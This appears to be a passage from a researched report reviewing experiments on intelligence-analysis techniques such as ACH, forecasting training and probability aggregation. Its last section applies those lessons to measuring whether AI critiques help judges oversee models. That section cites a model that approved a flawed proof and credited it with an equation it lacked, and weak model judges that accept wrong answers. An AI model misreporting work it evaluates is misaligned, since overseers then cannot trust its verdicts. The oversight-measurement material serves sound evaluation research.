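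The ACH group's error was 0.04 higher before rounding, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.11. The low end of that range would mean that ACH reduces error slightly, and the high end would mean that it raises error to about one and a half times the control group's. Mandel and colleagues calculate that a randomly chosen ACH user would have a 62 per cent chance of being less accurate than a randomly chosen control analyst, and they conclude that ACH can impede good assessments. That is too firm a conclusion about accuracy, because the interval includes zero and 25 analysts in each group were too few to settle a difference of this size. But the interval does make it unlikely that ACH greatly improves accuracy on problems like this one, which is what an agency would hope for if it trained all its staff in the method.

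Much of the error came from incoherence. The probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.77 in the ACH group and 1.54 in the control group. Psychologists call this an unpacking effect, in which people give more total probability to a list of specific possibilities than to the broader category that contains them. The same analysts gave totals close to 1 (0.95 and 0.98) when they only had to divide the probability between hostile and friendly.

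ACH users were less coherent than the other group on each test with four tribes, although the confidence intervals for those differences narrowly included zero. Probabilities that added up to more than 1 did account for a significantly larger share of the ACH group's error, 73 per cent against 50, and once the researchers adjusted everyone's figures to add up to 1, the two groups were almost equally accurate. ACH requires analysts to score each hypothesis but not to check that the resulting probabilities are consistent.

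The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they ranked the hypotheses. This matters because a supporter could argue that ACH is meant to rank hypotheses, not to put numbers on them. An analyst who says 80, 60, 90 and 85 per cent has given a poor set of probabilities but may still have chosen the right tribe. Mandel and colleagues compared each analyst's ordering with the correct one, using a rank correlation in which 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The groups averaged 0.29 and 0.24. Their written answers were also similar, with about a third of each group naming Conda, when pure guessing would have produced a quarter.

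The ties also count against this defence. Dhami and colleagues attribute them partly to the rating scale, which reduces twelve sets of exact percentages to five levels. A tie can be the right answer when the evidence is balanced, but here no two tribes were equally likely. If a method is meant to rank hypotheses, it is a serious defect that four in five of its users could not rank them all.

### Better use of evidence without better answers

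ACH clearly helped with one part of the task, rating the twelve cues. The researchers compared each analyst's ratings with probability gain, the amount a cue can be expected to raise the chance of naming the right tribe. An analyst who knows only the base rates should guess Dengo and will be right 45 per cent of the time. Also knowing whether the captive is under 40 raises this to 58.5 per cent, because the analyst can guess Dengo if he is and Bango if he is not. Age therefore has a gain of 13.5 percentage points. Social media use has a gain of zero, because Dengo remains at least as good a guess as any other whether or not the captive uses it.

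The ACH users' ratings correlated with the cues' actual gains at 0.68 on average, against 0.17 in the control group. This was by far the largest difference in the trial, and Mandel and colleagues had predicted it. Having to compare each item with every hypothesis in turn makes it easier to notice which items distinguish between the hypotheses.

Yet among ACH users, rating the cues well was only weakly related to the accuracy of the final judgment. The correlation between the quality of their ratings and their error was −0.10, compared with −0.42 in the control group, where analysts who rated the cues well tended to be more accurate. Mandel and colleagues suggest that working through the matrix row by row draws attention to the evidence but leaves the analyst with only a crude tally for combining it. They had not expected the weaker correlation and want others to try to replicate it. Caution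 is sensible because the confidence intervals for the two correlations overlap widely, and because nearly all the ACH users rated the cues well, which left little variation that could have predicted accuracy.

The difference in ratings matters more than the puzzle about correlations. ACH would have looked like a great success if the organisation had tested its trainees only on recognising useful evidence, which is a process measure.

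### What the analysts did with the method

Most of the 25 analysts trained in ACH did not use it entirely as its designer intended. All of them drew the matrix and rated the evidence, but only five relied solely on inconsistent evidence when they chose the likeliest tribe. Nineteen added up the evidence for and against each tribe, as most of the control group did. Only 11 produced the revised matrix required in step 4, with the evidence in order of usefulness, while another nine only deleted some rows. Fifteen checked whether their conclusion would survive a change in the evidence, compared with only one analyst in the control group.

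The ACH users were also less consistent. Only one applied the same rating standard to all the evidence, compared with four of the nine control analysts whose standard Dhami and colleagues could assess. In nine cases, an ACH user's final conclusion did not match their own matrix. This weakens the claim that structured techniques make reasoning easy to audit, because a reviewer who read one of those matrices would not have learned how the analyst reached the conclusion.

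Most of these departures were improvements in principle, because evidence in favour of a hypothesis is relevant to whether it is true, so they are unlikely to explain the poor results. The coded example above follows the rule exactly and produces a four-way tie. Training departments also need to know what happens when they teach ACH to ordinary analysts and ask them to use it, and the trial tested this. Even official versions of ACH differ. Dhami and colleagues point out that the British defence ministry's handbook tells analysts to score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores, which is a different method from the inconsistency rule.

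### Whether the task was too artificial

The trial supplied exact percentages, a complete list of hypotheses and a captive who could not lie, which analysts seldom have in practice. Mandel and colleagues accept this but see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a more ambiguous one.

Their reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the easy problem lacked some of the difficulties ACH is supposed to solve. The analysts had no initial preference for one tribe over another. The twelve cues fit on a single page, whereas the US government's manual recommends ACH for large amounts of data. Other experiments each include one or two of the missing difficulties.

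Cheikes, Brown and colleagues tested ACH with more evidence and an initially favoured explanation in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004). They published the same experiment again in 2008, with Paul Lehner as first author. Twenty-four employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, considered three explanations for the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. They read 60 items of evidence in four rounds, and the evidence in the early rounds favoured two of the explanations. After each round, they divided 100 points among the three explanations.

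The researchers measured confirmation bias as the correlation between people's confidence in an explanation and how favourably they rated the next round of evidence for it. The overall correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, not a significant difference. Among people with no experience of analysis, it was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without. Among those with experience, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, also not a significant difference.

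The large apparent benefit for beginners rests on seven people who used ACH and five who did not. The statistical test treated nine correlations per group as if they came from separate people, so it overstated the certainty. ACH users also rated the evidence as they read, while the others rated it at the end. The experiment could not measure accuracy, because nobody has conclusively established what caused the explosion. An earlier experiment by Folker could measure it, and Cheikes and colleagues report that ACH helped analysts find the right answer to only one of its two problems.

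Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that the British government taught its analysts, using a more realistic problem that she adapted from the intelligence about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reports her finding that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people received the evidence. The possibility that a source was lying had the most effect on how credible her participants found its report.

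Maegherman and colleagues (2020) tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) in criminal law and let people look for evidence as well as assess it. They gave 191 law students a case that pointed towards a suspect's guilt. Some students learned ACH, and the others received only information about cognitive bias. Both groups chose more questions that could clear the suspect than ones that could incriminate him, and they gave similar estimates of his guilt. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the ACH matrix.

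Those results could mean that the bias ACH is meant to correct is less common than its supporters assume. Among 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets who worked on invented problems, two-thirds chose answers consistent with weighing evidence for and against each hypothesis. Only 19 per cent appeared to count supporting evidence alone.

### Uncertain and overlapping evidence

The figures in the 50-analyst trial were also artificially exact and trustworthy. Karvetski and Mandel used vaguer evidence of varying reliability, asking 227 Canadian graduates recruited online to decide whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. In one case, a background check made it "likely" that the suspect was a street artist. An informant of unknown reliability agreed, but a completely reliable informant said the suspect was a gang member.

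Such a case has no right answer, so the researchers first asked each participant what probabilities the phrases meant to them. Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75 per cent and expects the two informants to be right 55 and 95 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, that person should give a 16 per cent probability that the suspect is a street artist. The researchers could then check whether each participant's judgments matched the beliefs that participant had stated. This tests coherence, which tends to be correlated with accuracy but is not the same thing.

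The ACH group did no better on any of the tests. In both groups, the probabilities participants gave the two possibilities added up to more than 1, and participants changed their minds less than their own figures implied they should. The six cases formed three pairs. The two cases in each pair differed only in which hypothesis each item of evidence favoured, so a consistent judge would give mirror-image answers. The average discrepancy was 0.22 with ACH and 0.18 without, a small difference on the edge of statistical significance. ACH users also gave weight to evidence they considered uninformative, which moved the scores about a third as much as conclusive evidence did.

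The participants were not analysts, and they learned ACH from a single slide and the instructions on the form. But the form took them through the ratings and had them add up only the inconsistent scores, so this experiment avoided a problem in the 50-analyst trial, where people skipped the central rule. ACH did not help even when people completed the tally.

Evidence also overlaps in real investigations, as when two reports come from the same source. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared ACH with a method that breaks Bayes' rule into steps, and neither made people more accurate. ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated cues as separate pieces of evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap easier to notice. Each cue gets its own row in the matrix, so if both count against a hypothesis, the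 analyst subtracts points twice for one fact.

### The matrix itself, and work in groups

Another experiment tested whether the layout of the matrix matters. In it, 161 staff and students at a British university received a problem with all the consistency ratings already filled in. Someone who counted only supporting evidence would choose hypothesis A, while someone who took account of contrary evidence would choose B. Most people who saw the standard ACH layout, with hypotheses in columns, chose A, as did most who read the same information as prose. When the hypotheses were in rows, most chose B. The finding needs repeating with other problems, but it suggests that a matrix might help if analysts put the hypotheses in rows.

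Heuer also recommended ACH as a framework for teams, because colleagues can use a shared matrix to find exactly where they disagree. Little research has tested this. *The CACHE study* (Convertino, Billman and colleagues, 2008) examined how the mix of opinions in a group affects bias. According to Dhami and colleagues, all nine of the study's three-student groups used ACH, so it cannot show whether they would have done better or worse without it.

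Mandel, a long-standing critic of structured techniques, co-wrote a critical review that identified six experiments on ACH and concluded that the method as a whole has little or no benefit and may do harm. He is an author of three of the six, so the negative findings may depend partly on him. But he had no part in the work of Cheikes, Whitesmith or Maegherman, and none of them found that ACH reliably reduced bias. The review advises agencies not to make ACH training or use compulsory, but says some parts of the method may be worth keeping.

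## Which other aids to judgment improved accuracy

Although ACH has had poor results, experimenters have found that a few other aids to judgment make people more accurate. Several others produced different gains, such as more ideas or better-argued reports.

### Step-by-step methods

The earliest favourable result came from Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant who worked with analysts at four of the US military's joint intelligence centres. He gave the same two problems to groups of 13 analysts trained in structured hypothesis testing, a method close to ACH, and to control groups of the same size who relied on intuition. The trained analysts gave more correct answers to both problems, but Artner and colleagues describe the gain as marked on one and slight on the other.

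With so few people, luck could explain the difference between the two problems. If 10 of 13 trained analysts and 5 of 13 untrained ones had found an answer, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in nine. Cheikes and colleagues add that both problems had fewer than 20 items of evidence, so Folker did not test the method on the large bodies of data for which the government's manual recommends ACH.

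In a January 2000 paper, Folker presented a choice between treating intelligence analysis as an art and treating it as a science, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006). If it is an art, agencies should measure the accuracy of each analyst's intuition and pick the analysts with the best records. If it is a science, they should train analysts to choose the right method for each problem. He favoured more structure, but either policy requires someone to record how accurate analysts' judgments are.

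A US Air Force team later found a larger effect. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs) as a Support System* (2023), Nelson, Maresca and colleagues gave 75 people recruited online a short mystery story with four hidden clues. Three clues each ruled out a wrong solution, and the fourth pointed to the right one. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of three groups. The control group read the story and answered. The second group used "scaffolding": they stated the problem, proposed a solution, justified it and evaluated it before answering. The third group used a procedure for breaking a question down into indicators, designed by Air Force specialists with more than 50 years' combined experience.

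In the scaffolding group, 15 people (60 per cent) found the right solution, compared with 6 (24 per cent) in each of the other groups. The specialists' procedure took about 21 minutes, nearly twice as long as reading and answering without it. Nelson and colleagues report that its users found more clues overall, so an agency that compared procedures by counting clues would have chosen the wrong one. Only one user of the specialists' procedure found the most important clue, compared with 11 people in the scaffolding group.

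The advantage of scaffolding is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although with groups of this size it could be anywhere from about 10 to 61 percentage points. The bigger problem is that everyone read the same story, and its solution depends on one sentence that is easy to miss. That favors any procedure that sends readers back to the text, and a different story might not. Four of the five people who went through the specialists' procedure all four times found the solution, so Nelson and colleagues want to test compulsory repetition. But those five chose to keep going, and people that persistent might have solved the mystery without help.

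IARPA funded a test of TRACE, a web application that let people use its aids in any order. Its designers thought that fixed sequences of steps suit few analysts. They compared TRACE with unaided reasoning and with a conventional technique that had a fixed order of steps, and the TRACE users produced the best reasoning. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which limits the scope for picking favourable results afterwards. But they were testing their own invention, and they graded the quality of people's written reasoning, not the accuracy of forecasts. Heuer preferred this kind of measure. He argued in 2009 that accuracy is a poor test of a technique because circumstances change and any probability estimate is hard to mark right or wrong. That is true of a single estimate, but the forecasting research below shows that accuracy can be judged across a few hundred.

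### Devil's advocacy

A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view so that a group has to confront evidence it would otherwise overlook. A 2023 review found research supporting devil's advocacy and brainstorming but none supporting ACH. Some of the devil's advocacy experiments it cites, beginning with one by Charles Schwenk and Richard Cosier in 1980, measured how accurately people made predictions. In *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Coulthart also concluded that conflict tends to improve the quality of analysis.

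Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which a devil's advocate did not get people to re-examine their assumptions and sometimes left them more confident in their existing view.

One explanation is that people treat an assigned critic differently from a sincere one. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared sincere dissenters with people who were openly playing the role. Sincere dissent prompted more original thinking, while people who faced a role-player tended to think of more arguments for their own side. Nemeth measured what people thought of, not whether they were right, but her result suggests how confidence could rise without good reason.

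Suppose a team gives its main hypothesis a 70 per cent probability, and a colleague argues against it. Because the colleague doesn't believe the opposing case and hasn't looked hard for its best arguments, the team would rebut it 95 per cent of the time if the hypothesis were true and 85 per cent of the time if it were false. By Bayes' rule, a successful rebuttal should raise the team's probability only to 72 per cent, so a team that leaves the meeting 80 or 90 per cent sure has given the rebuttal too much weight.

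The favourable and unfavourable findings are compatible, because a devil's advocate may help a group that has overlooked something important but falsely reassure one whose objections were all easy to answer. Agencies usually can't order someone to disagree sincerely, but they can look for an analyst who already does. They can also ask for the group's probability estimate before and after the exercise, which would at least show whether confidence is rising faster than accuracy.

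### Brainstorming and considering the opposite

Whether group brainstorming appears to help depends heavily on the comparison. Five people in a room will nearly always think of more ideas than one person alone, which is very weak evidence that meeting helps. Psychologists therefore compare them with a "nominal group" of five people who work separately. The researchers merge the five lists and remove duplicates. If each person lists ten ideas and 20 of the 50 are repeats, the nominal group has 30 ideas. A face-to-face group that produced 20 would have more ideas than any individual but fewer than the nominal group.

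Face-to-face groups usually do produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. In experiments published in 1987, Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe traced much of the loss to people having to take turns speaking, because they forget or drop their ideas while they wait. Coulthart, whose review had found the same disadvantage, found it again in a small experiment with 21 graduate students of intelligence. An agency can avoid most of the problem by having people write down their ideas alone before they meet. However, these studies counted ideas, not accurate judgments. More hypotheses help an analyst when the true one would otherwise be missing from the list, but someone still has to choose among them.

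A person who considers the opposite does alone what a devil's advocate does for a group. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this technique in 1984 on people with strong views about capital punishment, who read two studies of whether it deters murder. Readers normally find fault with whichever study contradicts their view. Telling them to be fair and objective did not reduce this bias. It disappeared when the researchers told them to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had been the opposite. The researchers measured bias rather than accuracy, because nobody could say which readers were right about deterrence.

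An earlier experiment by Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff (1980) came closer to testing accuracy. Participants answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. Those who first wrote down reasons for and against each answer were less overconfident, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to the share of questions they got right. Reducing overconfidence would not help the strategic analysts whose forecasts were already underconfident.

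### Scenarios, and forecasts to go with them

Scenario building has the worst record on accuracy of these techniques. Artner and colleagues cite two experiments that Tetlock described in 2005, in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. The unpacking effect, which inflated the analysts' totals in the ACH trial, is a likely cause, because each scenario an analyst writes splits the future into narrower possibilities. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* mentions an earlier pair of experiments in which Mandel asked students for the probability of a terrorist attack. When he split the question into attacks by Al Qaeda and attacks by anyone else, the two answers added up, on average, to 2.4 times the probability that students gave to an attack of any kind.

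Heuer and Pherson reply that agencies don't use scenarios to predict. That holds as long as nobody attaches probabilities to the scenarios, but officials will want to know which one is most likely.

Two recent proposals accept this and add forecasting to the older techniques. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, RAND, May 2026) argues that probabilities and carefully framed questions can strengthen scenario planning, red teams (groups that take an adversary's point of view) and other structured techniques without replacing them. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman) describes one way to do this. Planners write scenarios, identify the forces that would drive each one and the early signals of those forces, and turn the signals into questions with definite answers. A crowd of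 forecasters then gives each question a probability, and planners revise the scenarios when events surprise them.

They call their approach exploratory, and Stebbins and colleagues likewise argue for good practice. Neither proposal is evidence that the combination makes analysts more accurate than forecasting methods alone. The second has a practical advantage over ordinary scenario work, because its questions eventually resolve and an agency can score the answers.

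### Training people to forecast

The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Mellers helped to lead, was the best-known programme to score its forecasters from the start. It competed in a forecasting tournament that IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events, such as whether a government would fall by a certain date, and the organisers later compared these forecasts with what happened.

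They used the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared errors for every possible outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance that a ceasefire will hold and 30 per cent that it won't. If it holds, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)², or 0.18. If it collapses, the score is 0.98. A perfect forecast scores 0, a certain and wrong one scores 2, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.5. Many researchers count only one of the two squares, as in the scenario example earlier, which halves every figure. Either way, forecasters get the best average score by stating what they believe, without exaggerating or hedging.

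The project randomly assigned some volunteers to a course on probability that took less than an hour. It taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. Welton Chang, Mellers, Tetlock and a colleague reported in 2016 that the course improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent over the control group in each of four years. If untrained forecasters averaged 0.30, trained ones would have averaged about 0.27 or 0.28.

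The gain was modest, but it was in accuracy on real events, and it recurred. The success of the project's more famous "superforecasters" doesn't show what the course can do for an ordinary analyst, because the organisers picked them for their past scores and put them in teams, much as Folker's "art" policy would recommend. Volunteers who enjoy forecasting may also learn more readily than staff whom an agency sends on a course.

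Good forecasters also seem to start from past frequencies. RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* features a researcher who had the top accuracy score among its forecasters from May to September. He begins with historical data, breaks the question into parts and revisits his forecast as news arrives. ACH leaves out the first of these steps, though one forecaster's success is weak evidence that the step improves accuracy.

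Mandel trained intelligence analysts in that step directly, using natural sampling trees, which replace percentages with counts of people. In the problem about the four tribes, an analyst would picture 1,000 inhabitants: 450 Dengo, 300 Conda, 200 Bango and 50 Acanda. Of these, 405, 270, 20 and 5 respectively are under 40. If the captive is under 40, he is one of 700 people, of whom 405 are Dengo, so the probability that he is Dengo is 58 per cent. The analyst can't forget the base rates, because the counts include them from the start. The training improved analysts' performance on simpler problems with two categories.

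Feedback may also improve accuracy. When new geologists at Royal Dutch/Shell put the chance of finding oil at 50 per cent, they used to find it as little as 30 per cent of the time. The company had them make forecasts for past sites and immediately told them what the drillers had found. Afterwards, they found oil about half the time when they forecast a 50 per cent chance. This was a before-and-after comparison with no control group, but the improvement was large and the company could see it in its drilling results.

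### Correcting and averaging the answers

An organisation can also improve the estimates its analysts submit without changing their methods. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tried this with the 50 analysts from the ACH trial, whose probabilities for the four tribes added up to far more than 1.

Their first treatment replaced each analyst's answers with the closest set that adds up to 100 per cent. This usually means taking the same amount off each answer. If an analyst gives the tribes 30, 40, 50 and 40 per cent, the total is 160, and taking 15 points off each leaves 15, 25, 35 and 25. The right answers were 8, 15, 46 and 31, so the analyst's average error falls from 15 points to 8.5. The order of the tribes stays the same, so the treatment cannot correct an analyst's choice of the wrong tribe.

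The second treatment averaged the corrected answers of several analysts. Averaging helps when people err in different directions. If three analysts put Conda at 30, 50 and 70 per cent, they are off by about 15 points on average, but their mean of 50 is off by only 4. If they say 20, 30 and 40, all three are too low, and their mean is off by as much as the average analyst.

Correction alone cut the analysts' error by 35 per cent, and correcting and then averaging all 50 analysts' answers cut it by 61 per cent. The researchers applied the same treatments to random numbers. The last figure for random numbers in the table is the value that a large set of them would approach, because they average 25 per cent for each tribe.

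| Mean absolute error | As given | Corrected | Corrected and averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 analysts | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Random numbers | 0.33 | 0.21 | about 0.13 |

Mandel and colleagues report that correction and averaging improved random numbers by about as much as they improved the analysts' answers. They therefore caution against crediting the reduction in error to the wisdom of crowds. The correction moves any set of answers towards the region where the right answer must lie, and averaging removes scatter whether or not the answers reflect any knowledge. An analyst could have achieved roughly even the final figure of 0.09 by copying out the four base rates.

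Averaging more analysts' judgments did, however, bring the order of the four tribes steadily closer to the correct one, while averaging random numbers did not improve their order. So the analysts knew something about which tribes were likelier, and pooling their judgments made that knowledge easier to detect. Most of the reduction in error came from the first three analysts, so an agency would not need 50 to benefit.

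Simply dividing each answer by the total worked slightly better than the more elaborate correction, with an error of 0.13 instead of 0.15. Giving more weight to the analysts whose answers were more coherent did not help, although it had in earlier research on general knowledge. Mandel and colleagues suggest that coherence in those studies indicated who knew the facts, whereas here everyone was given the same facts. All of these figures come from one problem with one set of right answers, so they are a poor guide to how large the gains would be on other problems.

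Research on other problems supports the general approach. When analysts are too cautious, an agency can adjust their probabilities away from 50 per cent. One common formula squares the odds, so a forecast of 70 per cent (odds of 7 to 3) becomes 84 per cent (49 to 9). Mandel and Alan Barnes found that making real strategic forecasts more extreme removed much of the analysts' underconfidence. Stastny and Lehner (2018) found that forecasts from a classified prediction market, where analysts saw the pooled estimate as they made their own, were substantially more accurate than those the agencies had reached on the same questions by conventional means. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes pooling forecasts across all the US agencies.

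A formula can even be more accurate than the people whose judgments it is based on. In one study, 130 business students at the University of Chicago predicted applicants' grades from summary sheets. Researchers worked out how much weight the students had given to each factor on average, then applied those weights mechanically. The formula did better than 81 per cent of the students because it applied the same weights to every applicant, while the students could tire or change their minds between one applicant and the next.

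### What the more successful aids have in common

Most of the aids that improved accuracy correct an error that researchers had first measured in the people using them. The analysts' probabilities added up to more than 1, so adjusting them to add up to 1 helped. Strategic forecasters were too cautious, so making their forecasts more extreme helped. The same remedies reduce accuracy when used on the wrong group. If people are right 65 per cent of the time when they say 80 per cent, making their forecasts more extreme by squaring the odds turns the 80 into 94. Designers of structured techniques have seldom measured analysts' errors first.

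The successful aids also tend to deal with the last stage of a judgment, when someone turns evidence into an answer. Counting people in a tree, starting from past frequencies and averaging estimates all affect the final number. ACH and the Air Force specialists' procedure helped people notice evidence but gave them little or no help in combining it. Scaffolding is an exception, perhaps because noticing one clue was enough to solve that story. Dealing with the last stage doesn't guarantee success, since the method that Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin built from the steps of Bayes' rule made nobody more accurate.

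Part of the contrast comes from how researchers tested the aids. Forecasting methods could show a gain in accuracy because their developers scored forecasts from the beginning, while most studies of brainstorming and considering the opposite measured something else. Those techniques may well improve accuracy on some problems, but hardly anyone has compared them with forecasting training or simple averaging on the same questions. An agency choosing between them therefore has to weigh a measured gain of 6 to 11 per cent against gains that nobody has expressed in the same units.

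## Choosing what to measure when AI critiques help a judge

A laboratory testing an oversight protocol can keep its gains comparable by choosing an outcome measure before the trial begins. Critique is a convenient protocol to start with, because researchers have tried nearly every available outcome measure on it. The most important outcome is whether the judge reaches the right verdict, but the early experiments mostly measured other things.

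### What the early experiments counted

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave people a model's critiques to help them find flaws in answers. People with the critiques listed more flaws of every severity, with the largest increase in minor ones, and rated the answers lower. Two years later, McAleese and colleagues trained models to critique code. Evaluators preferred the model's critique to a human reviewer's in 63 per cent of cases, and the models caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. A person working with a model caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

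Neither set of measures shows whether a judge who had to accept or reject the answer would have been right more often. Lower ratings are an improvement only if unaided raters are too generous. Even then, the judge's decisions may not improve. Analysts who used ACH were much better than other analysts at rating evidence, but their conclusions were no more accurate.

The number of flaws reviewers report can change a lot when an AI system points some out. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes a review system for AI-generated video advertisements. When five reviewers could see the AI's findings, a majority of them marked the product as wrong in 58 per cent of scenes. When the findings were hidden for the same 60 advertisements, reviewers marked it wrong in 26 per cent of scenes on average. The median review took 4.1 minutes with the findings and 2.9 minutes without them.

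The higher figure might mean that the AI helped people notice real faults. One reviewer's attention faded without it, which fits that explanation. But giving a finding a thumbs up automatically copied it into the reviewer's own assessment, so the figure could also reflect how easy it was to agree. The figures also differ in kind, since one is a majority vote and the other is an average. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* therefore treats such shares as evidence of where the marks came from, not of accuracy.

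### Deciding what counts as right

Scoring verdicts requires an answer key that matches the judge's job. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) gave models mathematics solutions that reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The flawed solution cites invented principles, such as a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", and declares that there must be 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, gave the solution full marks and credited it with an equation it did not contain.

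Leading models passed between 17 and 48 per cent of such solutions as flawless, although they could solve nearly all the problems themselves. They often worked out the answer and checked that the solution reached the same one, instead of following its steps. Members of the public passed about a quarter of the solutions in an easier subset.

If the key covers only final answers, a judge who accepts the solution about the trucks is right, because its final answer is correct. That key is reasonable for a laboratory that needs only the number. A laboratory that wants to approve proofs or research plans also needs sound reasoning, so its key should mark the solution wrong. The choice of key can reverse the apparent effect of critique. If a critic persuades the judge to reject this solution, the critic has caused an error under the first key but prevented one under the second.

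The choice of grader matters too when a model decides which answers are right. *RAudit* (2026) examines models that revise their answers after a critique. It calculates the net effect of critique as the number of answers that change from wrong to right, minus the number that change from right to wrong. When the stricter GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-4o as grader of the same 1,000 cases, the net effect for some models changed from positive to negative. For example, suppose a lenient grader counts 12 answers corrected and 7 made wrong, a net gain of 5. A stricter grader might accept only 8 of those corrections and count 9 answers made wrong, a net loss of 1.

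A laboratory that relies on a model's grades should check a sample of them with a more reliable method, such as running the program or asking an expert. The people who write the answer key should not see the critiques, because a persuasive but mistaken critique can mislead both them and the judge, and the judge's error would then be counted as a success.

### Two kinds of error

A judge can err by approving a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or rejecting a right one (a false rejection). Suppose three judges each rule on the same 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong.

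| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| False rejections | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| False acceptances | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 84% | 78% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Judge A accepts every answer and catches none of the 20 wrong ones, yet has higher accuracy than judge C, who catches 18, because most of the answers are right. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1 instead of accuracy. In their experiments, the share of right answers varied between settings, and some protocols made judges more inclined to agree with whoever had proposed the answer.

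Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for how well the judge classifies right answers and one for how well it classifies wrong ones. Each score is 2*c*/(2*c* + *e*), where *c* is the number of answers of that type that the judge classified correctly and *e* is the judge's total number of errors. Judge B makes 16 errors, so its score is 140/156, or 0.90, for right answers and 28/44, or 0.64, for wrong answers. The average is 0.77. Judge A scores 0.89 on right answers but zero on wrong ones, so its average is only 0.44.

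The Matthews correlation measures how closely the verdicts track the truth. It runs from −1 to 1, and verdicts unrelated to the truth score 0. The numerator is the product of the numbers of the two kinds of correct verdict minus the product of the numbers of the two kinds of error. The denominator is the square root of the product of the numbers of accepted, rejected, right and wrong answers. For judge B this gives (70 × 14 − 6 × 10)/√(76 × 24 × 80 × 20), or 0.54. Judge C also scores 0.54. For judge A the formula divides zero by zero, and researchers usually record the result as 0.

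Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation to track a judge's performance while models train against it. They chose it because it accounts for both correct and incorrect acceptances and rejections, so it can reveal a judge who has become too lenient or too harsh. It is also less sensitive than accuracy to the proportion of right answers among those being judged.

None of these measures can settle the choice between B and C, because that depends on how bad each kind of error is. Compared with B, judge C makes four fewer false acceptances and ten more false rejections, so C is better only if a false acceptance is more than 2.5 times as bad as a false rejection. If a false rejection wastes an hour of an engineer's time and a false acceptance takes five hours to repair, B's errors use 40 hours and C's use 30. If the repair takes one hour, B's errors use 16 hours and C's use 22. Judge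 A would be the best of the three if the repair took less than about 43 minutes.

The proportion of right answers also matters. Suppose B and C keep the same error rates on a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. B's accuracy falls to 79 per cent and C's rises to 82.5 per cent, so their order reverses. But if 95 of every 100 answers are right in actual use, C's extra caution is worthwhile only if a false acceptance does at least about 12 times as much harm as a false rejection. A trial on a balanced set of answers can therefore lead the laboratory to choose the wrong judge for everyday work, unless it recalculates the results for the proportion of right answers it expects.

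Real judges can be as lopsided as these invented ones. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 programmers checked assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a program's output breaks a stated rule. They falsely rejected 26 per cent of the correct assertions and falsely accepted 51 per cent of the incorrect ones.

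One function in the study returned the elements two lists had in common, sorted and without duplicates. The incorrect assertion for it did not remove duplicates, so it would have rejected a correct result whenever the first list repeated a shared element. Only 10 per cent of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed it was wrong, while 92 per cent of those who saw the correct one approved it. Average accuracy on the function was about 50 per cent, which guessing would also produce.

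### Experiments that scored the verdict

Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 measured whether critiques and similar aids led to more correct verdicts. The best results came from models judging other models. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a weaker model accepted or rejected a stronger model's solutions to programming problems or visual logic puzzles. For three of the five pairs of models tested, the judge's macro-F1 was 7 to 16 points higher with a critic than with only the stronger model's defense of its own solution.

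These experiments used debate, but the later rounds of argument made little difference to the judge's verdicts. When the judge read only one independent critique, its verdicts matched those from the full debate 94 to 99 per cent of the time. Critique therefore provided most of the benefit of debate while using fewer resources.

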